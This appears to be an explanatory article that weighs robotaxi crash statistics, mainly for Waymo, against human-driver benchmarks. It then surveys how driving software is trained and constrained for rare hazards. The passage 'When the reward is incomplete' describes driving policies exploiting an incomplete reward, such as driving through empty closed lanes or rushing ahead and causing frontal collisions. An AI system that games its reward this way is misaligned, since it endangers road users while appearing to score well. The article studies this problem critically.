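The benchmark of six is also doubtful. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on such roads are less likely to kill, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving there than people do, the right benchmark might be lower. If it were four, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about a quarter of the time.

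If the ratio of actual to expected crashes stayed the same, doubling the mileage would give four crashes against twelve expected, which would be a statistically significant reduction. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 16 months. However, the comparison won't include every later death, because Waymo analyzes only five areas. Dallas isn't one of them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car there hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died.

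### The insurance institute's count

Teoh and colleagues examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They first merged duplicate records and discarded incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that weren't crashes, which left 736 automated-car crashes. They then removed the crashes that people wouldn't have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

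The three researchers then read the companies' description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. A judgment stood if at least two of them agreed, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They judged 159 crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

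Such judgments are subjective, but the federal reports provide a check on them. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes that the researchers had rated as reportable, compared with 16 percent of those they had rated as not reportable. The researchers also counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

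Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues give the difference as 3 percent, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives it as 4 percent. Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, too few to tell whose rate was higher. Its true rate could have been an eighth of the human rate or nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected from Waymo's benchmark.

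#### Two benchmarks for San Francisco

The IIHS study can also be used to check Waymo's benchmark. The table shows how many human-driven vehicles were in injury crashes per million miles, without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The two figures agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times that of Teoh and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the places where its cars drive, mainly in the dense city. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious crashes that its benchmark predicts, so an error there would have a large effect on the total.

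If we reduce the San Francisco part of the serious-injury benchmark by the same factor of 3.6, the expected total falls from 58 to about 34. The three recorded crashes would then be 91 percent fewer than expected, with an interval of 75 to 98 percent. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark, but the advantage remains large with either one.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. That was 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers insured in the same zip codes. Compared only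 with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. If we treat those counts as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is 77 to 95 percent for property claims and 71 to 99 percent for injury claims.

Insurance claims are useful because the people who file them have no reason to protect Waymo, and nobody has to call the police. But liability claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be responsible. If a Waymo car brakes hard needlessly and is hit from behind, these claims can miss the crash because the other car's insurer will probably pay.

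### Which crashes driverless cars have

The overall reduction combines very different results for different kinds of crash. The table shows the main categories of Waymo crashes with a reported injury, through June 2026.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
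| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver hits the Waymo car. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo car was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

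A fleet that often braked without reason might be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues found 40 percent fewer of these crashes among two-vehicle crashes, but with only 13 cases, the uncertainty interval runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The evidence is clearer for crashes in which Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle, which happened only twice, 91 percent less often per mile than with human drivers.

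#### A comparison without mileage

Jang's crash-type study covers every company that files federal reports, because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model read the company's description of each crash and assigned it a type from the government's scheme. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles, using several definitions of a reportable crash.

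Two differences held under all of them. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times as large), and so did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). The single-vehicle result is more secure because the language model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which would make the difference look smaller. The federal data has no field that could confirm how the model classified turning crashes.

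In rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. Jang calculated the driverless ratio from the recorded points of contact because the language model, working from the crash descriptions, had identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle. The companies write those descriptions, and the model's output tended to match their account.

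The ratio would be misleading if driverless cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Jang sees no sign of this, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones. That doesn't rule out abrupt braking as a cause, since a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

Shares also can't show how often cars crash. If a fleet had twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and the same number of every other kind, the shares of the other kinds would fall even though those crashes were no less frequent. For Waymo, the per-mile figures show that single-vehicle and intersection crashes are rarer than for human drivers. Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Most of the others came from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023,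 so the results show little about companies that began service later.

### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese fleets

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that the federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, and the other US companies don't, so outsiders can count those companies' crashes but can't calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

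Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. The four driverless crashes would be ten per million miles if the cars drove 400,000 driverless miles in that time, or one per million if they drove 4 million. The human rate in the IIHS study is between these two, and that study might not have counted crashes that slow.

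The size of the fleet doesn't resolve this. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated in October that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis, including Model Ys, but did not estimate how far they had driven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, argues that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than mileage, but much of its evidence comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, not the robotaxis.

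Tesla also used to black out the descriptions in its federal reports, so readers couldn't tell what had happened, but that has begun to change. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account from September 2026, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

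Zoox, which runs a small service in Las Vegas, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a test driver on board. In one, a Zoox car stopped in a crosswalk to let an oncoming driver turn, and a scooter rider who entered against the light swerved and hit the car's corner. Such accounts can reveal a hazard, but without mileage they don't show whether Zoox's cars crash more or less often than Waymo's.

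Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors in China remove posts about automated cars crashing or having problems. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Neither this one widely reported failure nor the lack of other reports is enough to estimate a crash rate.

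### Objections to the comparison

#### Many releases in one total

Waymo's 271 million miles through June 2026 cover every software release it has used in driverless service, so the record doesn't describe any one version. Waymo says that separating the releases would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It had recorded 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37 percent of the total came from the next six months.

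Subtracting the figures through March 2026 from those through June gives a rough check. In those three months, Waymo's cars had about 30 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 160. Allowing for rounding, that is a reduction of 80 to 86 percent, close to the overall figure. If Waymo didn't revise its benchmark in between, this suggests that newer software hasn't performed worse, but it doesn't show how the next release will perform.

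Insurers have the same difficulty. In his pricing paper, Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give to a city's own crash record, with the rest going to the average across cities. Even with 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, the weights were only 12 to 46 percent. Splitting each city's record by software release would leave even less data for each estimate.

#### A changing mix of roads

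Phoenix accounted for 40 percent of Waymo's miles through December 2025 and 34 percent through June 2026. Waymo's crash rate could therefore change even if its driving in each city stayed the same. The benchmark largely corrects for this, because its expected number of crashes also depends on where the cars drove.

The IIHS study is more exposed to this problem because it pools human miles from all four cities. Los Angeles supplied 41 percent of the human miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's. But weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city changes the reduction only from 68 to 67 percent. The corrections can't account for conditions that neither Waymo's cars nor the human drivers in the comparison have driven in, such as heavy snow.

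#### A company that analyzes its own data

Waymo chooses the outcomes, the benchmark and the corrections, and it benefits from a good result. But it publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis, and it documents changes in method. In March 2025, it began to include injuries of unknown severity, which can only raise its crash count (Waymo, 2025). It also introduced the adjustment for location, which raises the human benchmark where its cars drive disproportionately in dangerous areas.

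The IIHS study used different methods and also found a large reduction, but it isn't fully independent of Waymo. It relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if its cars had driven 16 million miles in the study period instead of the 50 million it reported.

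Missing or misleading crash reports are a more realistic concern. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. Companies face penalties for such failures, and serious crashes are hard to hide, so the risk of misreporting is greater for minor crashes and for details of what the car did.

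#### Hazards that averages hide

After the IIHS results came out, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video" (quoted by Smart Cities Dive). That is sound advice for judging a fleet's overall crash rate, but it is less useful for judging a particular hazard, which may have caused no crashes yet.

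Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo reported no collisions from this, so these incidents don't appear in the crash statistics. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo said it had corrected the software. Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out the closed freeway ramps described in Miller (2026), *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, because it covers only surface streets.

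The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Police records also omit vehicles that weren't hit, so this keeps the two sides consistent, but it removes some crashes that a robotaxi helped to cause. In October 2025, near the Golden Gate Bridge, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV driver steered around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

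Even a hazard that causes serious crashes could be hard to see in the total. If one kind of mistake had caused three more serious crashes over the 271 million miles, Waymo's count would have doubled to six, but the reduction would have fallen only from 95 to 90 percent.

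## How driving software is trained and constrained for rare situations

A company whose cars pass stopped school buses or enter closed ramps has to correct this behavior before it shows up in crash statistics. Training the software on more human driving would add few examples of the situations where it needs the most help, because careful drivers seldom get into them.

### Why imitation teaches little about recovery

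In imitation learning, a neural network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. The simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the network to predict the driver's steering and braking from the scene at each recorded moment, treating each moment as a separate example. The trained network is called a policy.

Recordings contain many examples of driving in the middle of a lane but very few of returning from half a meter over the line. After a small mistake, the policy is therefore in a situation that is rare in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) note in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* that, in the worst case, behavior cloning's error grows with the square of the drive's length.

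Suppose a driving policy makes an error that takes it off course once every 10,000 steps, and a drive lasts 1,000 steps. If it recovers after one step, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course per drive. If it never recovers, about one drive in ten has an error, which leaves it off course for about 500 steps, so the average is about 50 steps per drive. With error probability ε per step and T steps per drive, the two averages are εT and about εT²/2.

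Imitation also gives the network no direct penalty for a crash. A path 30 centimeters from the human driver's counts as the same error whether it leads toward an empty lane or a cyclist. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the network can learn correlations instead of causes. It might learn, for instance, that a car slowing down usually keeps slowing, without learning that a pedestrian is the reason to brake.

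A policy can therefore get worse at driving even as its imitation improves. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, tested longer training on recordings. That version predicted human paths more accurately than the related versions, but in simulated driving it added the most failures that were the car's fault.

One response is to collect examples of recovery. In DAgger, which *OPTED* (2026) builds on, the policy drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and the policy trains on those examples too. Human takeovers can also provide such examples. In a simulation in *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a policy approaching a pedestrian braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit them. Training it to imitate takeovers raised its success rate to 75 percent across five kinds of difficult scene.

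Adding crash recordings without such corrections may not help. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that training an existing policy further on a collision dataset produced almost no gain on new routes and made driving slightly worse overall. The policy improved only when it also received a signal of how close it was to a collision.

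### Showing the network more hard scenes

Even when logs contain useful examples, they contain far more ordinary driving. Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo estimated from a random sample that Waymo's car was the only moving road user in half of the recorded segments. In another quarter, other road users were often too far away to affect it.

The team trained a separate network to predict how difficult a driving segment would be, using 5,600 segments in which experimental planning software had crashed or nearly crashed in simulation and 80,000 in which it hadn't. They then scored more than 5 million ten-second segments, divided them into tenths by difficulty and trained a policy by imitation, drawing more examples from the harder tenths.

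A training schedule that changes the examples in this way is called a curriculum. The best one began with equal shares from each tenth of the difficulty range, and by the end the hardest tenth supplied about 35 percent of the examples and the easiest about 1 percent. The table shows results on a random sample of later driving. A failure means that the car collided, left the road or left the planned route.

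| Training data | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest tenth only | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| Hardest tenth only | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Gradual shift toward hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Ten times as much ordinary data made no measurable difference. The gradual curriculum cut collisions by about 14 percent, roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so the gain is probably real but modest.

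The policy trained only on the hardest tenth of the training data did well in hard scenes, but in easy scenes it did no better than a policy trained on a random tenth and was especially prone to leave the road or its route. A fleet drives most of its miles in easy scenes, so a small loss there can cancel a large gain in hard ones.

Oversampling can also make the policy overestimate how likely rare events are. If pedestrians step out a thousand times more often in training than on the road, the car may brake for people who are only waiting at the curb. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating dangerous behavior makes driving too cautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

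The difficulty score is also limited because it reflects the crashes and near misses of earlier planners, so a red light that none of them ran is scored as easy. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that their training labels leave out traffic violations, so a car that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not count as a failure.

### Adding rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing penalty, here by training the driving policy instead of the traffic around it. The policy also practices recovering from its own mistakes, because they affect the situations it faces next in simulation.

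Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by Waymo, combined this with imitation. They trained a policy π to maximize

E[Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ × E_D[ln π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward R for taking action a in situation s, with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. The second term, weighted by λ, is the average log-probability that the policy gives to what human drivers did in the dataset D. Both terms guide the policy in scenes like those in the recordings, but only the reward guides it in scenes unlike any of them.

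The reward only penalized the policy for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the road's edge, with larger penalties at closer distances. The policy had to learn everything else, including traffic rules, by imitation.

The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and the table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of that driving. A failure is a collision or leaving the road within a ten-second segment. Progress is the distance the policy covers as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

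| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practiced in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method's widely quoted 38 percent reduction in failures was measured against the better form of imitation in the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, the combined method was no safer than that form of imitation and drove noticeably more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the driving much less safe, but a large reward made the driving worse.

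Replayed traffic can't react to the policy, which complicates the comparison. In 15 of the 40 failures of the combined method that Lu and colleagues examined, a simulated road user ran into the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures of the imitation policy. Attentive drivers would avoid some of these crashes, but a car that hesitates in an intersection can also cause a crash on real roads.

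#### Newer versions

*RAD* (2025) applied the idea to a policy that drives from camera images. The paper rebuilt 4,305 risky moments from real drives as three-dimensional scenes, so the simulator could show the policy what it would see from a new position. It trained the policy on 3,968 of these scenes and tested it on the other 337.

The policy collided in 22.9 percent of the test scenes when trained by imitation alone, 14.3 percent when trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 8.9 percent when trained with four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation. These scenes were dense and chosen for their danger, so the percentages don't measure crashes per mile. The other road users again followed their recorded paths.

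The successor by Gao and colleagues uses two networks. One generates many possible paths, and the other, trained by reinforcement learning, ranks them by how the drive is likely to turn out. Ranking paths is easier than using a single score to correct every point along a path. The researchers report that the system had 56 percent fewer collisions than strong planners trained by imitation, and they also tried it in real traffic.

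A similar mixture can prepare a policy for a city with no recorded driving. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on Boston data, then let copies of it drive among one another on a map of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, with a penalty that kept the policy close to its original driving style. The adapted policy reached its goal in more than 90 percent of nine-second scenarios, up from 42 percent without the adaptation. The method needs a map and general facts such as speed limits, but the map does not include temporary changes such as upcoming lane closures.

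#### When the reward is incomplete

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize whatever the reward measures. The 2022 Waymo reward would not penalize a car for driving through an empty closed lane, as long as it stayed away from other vehicles and the edge of the road. To prevent that, the engineers would have to rely on imitation learning or add a penalty for driving through closures.

Pressure to make progress can also do harm. The final policy in *Lao Siji* had 44 at-fault frontal collisions over three training runs. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of them, and in 31 of those the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The researchers suspect that two rules that kept the car from driving too slowly were responsible, but they didn't test this by removing the rules.

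*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a policy can drift during reinforcement learning until it drives worse than the imitation policy it started from. The curse of rarity also weakens this kind of training, because crashes seldom occur in ordinary simulated traffic. This is one reason to make the simulated traffic more dangerous.

### Training against difficult traffic

In closed-loop adversarial training, other road users try to make the policy fail while the policy learns to cope with them. If J is the reward the policy earns, its settings are θ and the attacker's settings are ψ, the contest is

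max over θ of [min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)]

The earlier adversarial searches left the driving software unchanged. Here the software changes after each round, and the attacker looks for new weaknesses.

An attacker rewarded only for crashes may cause unavoidable ones, such as by swerving into the side of the policy's car. The policy loses points whatever it does, so it can learn only to stay away from other cars altogether.

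Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tried to remove such cases. They trained the attacker to favor situations that a rule-based expert could survive, and concentrated training on scenes where another network predicted that the current policy would fail. They trained the policies on 382 scenes from Waymo's public data and tested them on 98 others.

| Training | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes against attackers |
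|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary attacks | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Survivable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Survivable attacks, chosen to match weaknesses | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The complete method clearly helped, but the policy still crashed in 12 percent of nine-second scenes, which is far too often for use on a road. The evidence about the effect of removing unavoidable attacks is weaker. Only 4 percent of the original attacks were unavoidable, and removing them changed the crash rate in normal traffic by less than the variation between training runs.

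The definition of "survivable" was also generous. The expert knew exactly where every other vehicle would go, so it could start braking before there was any sign of danger. A car without that knowledge might have had no way to survive some of the attacks that passed the test.

#### Learning to fear the wrong things

Even attacks that a car can survive may train it to overestimate how often rare behavior occurs. Suppose that one in a thousand cars that drift slightly toward the lane line on real roads goes on to cut in dangerously, but half of them do in training. A policy that learns the training odds will brake for every drift. On real roads, it will brake needlessly 999 times for each useful braking, and each needless braking risks a rear-end collision.

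*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) limits this by tying the attacker to natural traffic. The probability of an attack is proportional to

natural probability × e^(−J/τ)

so an attack becomes more likely if it costs the policy a lot of reward, but an almost impossible maneuver remains unlikely. The setting τ controls the balance. When it is close to zero the attacker always picks the worst case, and when it is large the traffic is nearly natural. The policies learned less at either extreme.

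The researchers also tested their policies on dangerous scenes from real recordings. Policies trained with the attacker had near misses in 63 percent of the scenes, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on replayed traffic. This is better evidence than success against the attacker because the policies had not trained on those events. *RCG* (2025) takes a different approach to realism and bases its attackers' maneuvers on the structure of real crashes.

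#### Generated scenes

Developers can also generate rare scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) produces artificial multi-camera recordings of scenes such as work zones for training. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) generates whole trips, including camera and lidar data and road users that respond to the car.

Training in simulation can make a driving policy too careless rather than too cautious. Baidu's simulated road users receive heavy penalties for collisions during training, and by default another program checks each of their moves and can step in to prevent a crash. A policy trained among them might learn to rely on other people always getting out of the way. Designers can make the simulated road users more aggressive, but then they have to decide how aggressive real people are, which is the same problem of simulator realism that affects testing.

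### Limits that the planner may not break

Training changes what a policy is likely to do but doesn't guarantee any particular behavior. Developers can add explicit rules that override a plan if it would leave too little room around the car. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017.

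Its simplest rule sets the gap a car must leave behind another in the same lane. The derivation assumes the worst behavior that the designers consider reasonable:

1. The front car, traveling at speed v_f, brakes as hard as B. It stops after v_f²/(2B).
2. The rear car, traveling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. Until then it may still be accelerating at a, so it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
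3. The rear car then brakes at b or harder. It needs at most (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.

The safe distance is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the formula requires no gap. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as B is at least as large as b.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The robotaxi behind travels 10.25 meters before it brakes, speeding up to 21 m/s, and another 55.1 meters while braking. The front car stops in 25 meters. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 meters, a gap of two seconds.

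| Change to the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 57 m |
| Robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Robotaxi brakes at only 2.5 m/s² | 73 m |
| Front car hits a wreck and stops at once | 65 m |

A computer can respond faster than a person, but the braking assumption has a larger effect. If the developer assumes the robotaxi can brake at 8 m/s², it can follow at 13 meters. If worn tires then limit the robotaxi to 4 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the robotaxi could hit it about two seconds later without breaking the rule. At impact, the robotaxi would be traveling at 34 mph and the other car at 10 mph.

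The software must also brake as hard as the formula assumes. Autoware and the policy in *Improving While Deployed* both kept their braking to about 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian, so checking how hard the brakes can stop the car isn't enough.

Other drivers can make the rule impossible to follow. In the earlier example, a van traveling at 15 m/s cuts in 7 meters ahead of a robotaxi traveling at 20 m/s. The safe distance is now 51 meters. Under RSS, the robotaxi isn't at fault for the short gap, but after the response time it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If the van keeps its speed, gentler braking would be enough, and the harder braking could surprise the driver behind.

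Liu and Feng object that the assumptions behind formal methods can depend on the scene and are hard to verify. For example, a value of b that suits dry asphalt is wrong on ice, so the car has to detect which surface it is on. The formula also assumes the positions of other vehicles are correct, so it offers no protection from a truck that the perception software misses. The formula is still useful because it can block a dangerous plan from a neural network in a situation that was absent from the network's training data.

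### Recognizing the unfamiliar

Driving software can also check for signs that its training doesn't apply. One method trains several networks on the same data and compares their plans, which tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes. Another measures surprise, as in the log searches, to detect when other road users stop behaving as predicted.

It is hard to know how reliable such a warning is. Mei and colleagues picked training scenes with a network that predicted whether a policy would succeed, and its predictions were right 73 percent of the time. Among the 10 percent of scenes it rated most likely to end in failure, 88.5 percent did. But about half of all scenes in that test ended in failure, whereas almost none do on the road.

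Suppose one in 100,000 ten-second segments of driving is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 ordinary segments. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 mph would get about 520 correct warnings and 5,800 false ones, and would miss about 60 unfamiliar situations. If the cars stopped for every warning, more than nine stops in ten would be unnecessary.

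Some errors also produce no warning. If perception software misreads a closed ramp as open, the scene looks ordinary, and several networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

#### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is the mildest response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the software more time to interpret the scene. It has little downside on a residential street, but on a freeway, a car traveling far below the speed of traffic is itself a hazard.

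Stopping can increase the danger, depending on where the car stops, as the crash around a stopped Waymo car near the Golden Gate Bridge showed. A car that pulls onto a wide shoulder is likely to be much safer than one that stops where it happens to be. Stopping as a fallback therefore needs its own planning and testing, which should check that the car can still reach a suitable place whichever part of the system has failed.

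The car can also request help from a remote adviser, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car usually keeps driving itself. At 20 m/s it covers 200 meters during a ten-second wait, so remote advice can't prevent an imminent collision. The advice is more useful after the car has slowed or stopped, for example to confirm that it may cross a solid line to pass a fallen tree.

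Cars' requests for help tend to arrive together. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that many of them sent requests for confirmation and the backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars send requests at once and 50 advisers take 30 seconds per answer, the last car will wait ten minutes, possibly in an intersection that an ambulance needs to cross.

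### What each remedy has to know in advance

The remedies differ in how much their developers must know about a hazard before it occurs.

| Remedy | What developers need beforehand | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Recordings of the situation and a way to recognize it as hard | Events missing from the logs or scored as easy |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator that includes the situation and a reward that penalizes the mistake | Violations without a collision, such as entering an empty work zone |
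| Adversarial training | Who might misbehave, and what behavior is plausible | Dangers without an attacker |
| RSS | Limits on braking, acceleration and response time | Objects that perception doesn't detect |
| Detection of the unfamiliar | A good sample of familiar driving | Scenes that the software misreads with confidence |

The most direct remedy for the closed freeway ramp is to search the logs for closures and add a penalty for entering them, but someone has to think of closures first. RSS and run-time detection don't need a description of each hazard. However, RSS requires larger gaps between cars, run-time detection produces false alarms, and neither would necessarily keep a car out of an empty closed lane.

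A rare error at an ordinary red light is even harder to catch, because nothing in the scene is unusual enough for a search or detector to find. A separate rule against crossing the stop line on red would help if the planner made the mistake, but not if the perception software misidentified the light as green.

### Why familiar tests overstate the gain

Software that passes the scenes it was retrained on can now handle those scenes, but it may have learned their details instead of the general lesson. Suppose the old release entered 50 of 100 recorded closures used for training and 50 of 100 others kept out of training. If the new release enters 5 of the first group and 35 of the second, entries have fallen by 90 percent on the training scenes but only 30 percent on the unseen ones.

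Driving software can appear to improve when it is retested on scenes it previously failed, even if it hasn't changed. If a release fails at random in one of every ten runs, it will fail about 100 times in 1,000 scenes. If the same release is run again on those 100 failed scenes, it should fail about ten times, which looks like a 90 percent reduction in failures. To avoid this, engineers can run the old and new releases several times each on fresh scenes.

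Reusing a test set also makes its results less reliable. *RAD* compared five ratios on the same 337 scenes that supplied its headline result, and four steps to one did best. That ratio had a collision rate of 8.9 percent, or about 30 collisions, against 42 for eight to one, so part of its lead may be luck. Scenes kept unused until the end would give a fairer figure.

Scenes from the same drive are often nearly identical, so splitting them at random can put near-copies of training scenes in the test set. Lu and colleagues kept all of a vehicle's driving from a given day in either the training set or the test set. Bronstein and colleagues tested on driving from a later period than their training data.

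Even new test scenes can be too similar to the training scenes if they contain the same artificial problem. *LaWanle* (2026) trained a policy to recover after the simulator had pushed it off course, and the policy got better at handling such pushes. The study then tested retrained versions on 57 turns in another simulator, where any errors were the policy's own. None did measurably better than a control, and each ended off the road in 6 to 11 of the turns, compared with one for the control. A company that claims its cars can handle unfamiliar closures should therefore leave at least one whole kind of closure out of training and test on it.

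## How incomplete evidence is used to release, restrict or correct a vehicle

A company preparing to release retrained driving software has simulation results, track tests, mileage from older software and a list of known problems. None of these settles whether the cars are ready to carry passengers. Someone has to decide that on incomplete evidence, along with where and how far the cars may drive and what would justify taking them off the road.

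### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Its main claim is usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers divide that claim into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or a driving record can support each one.

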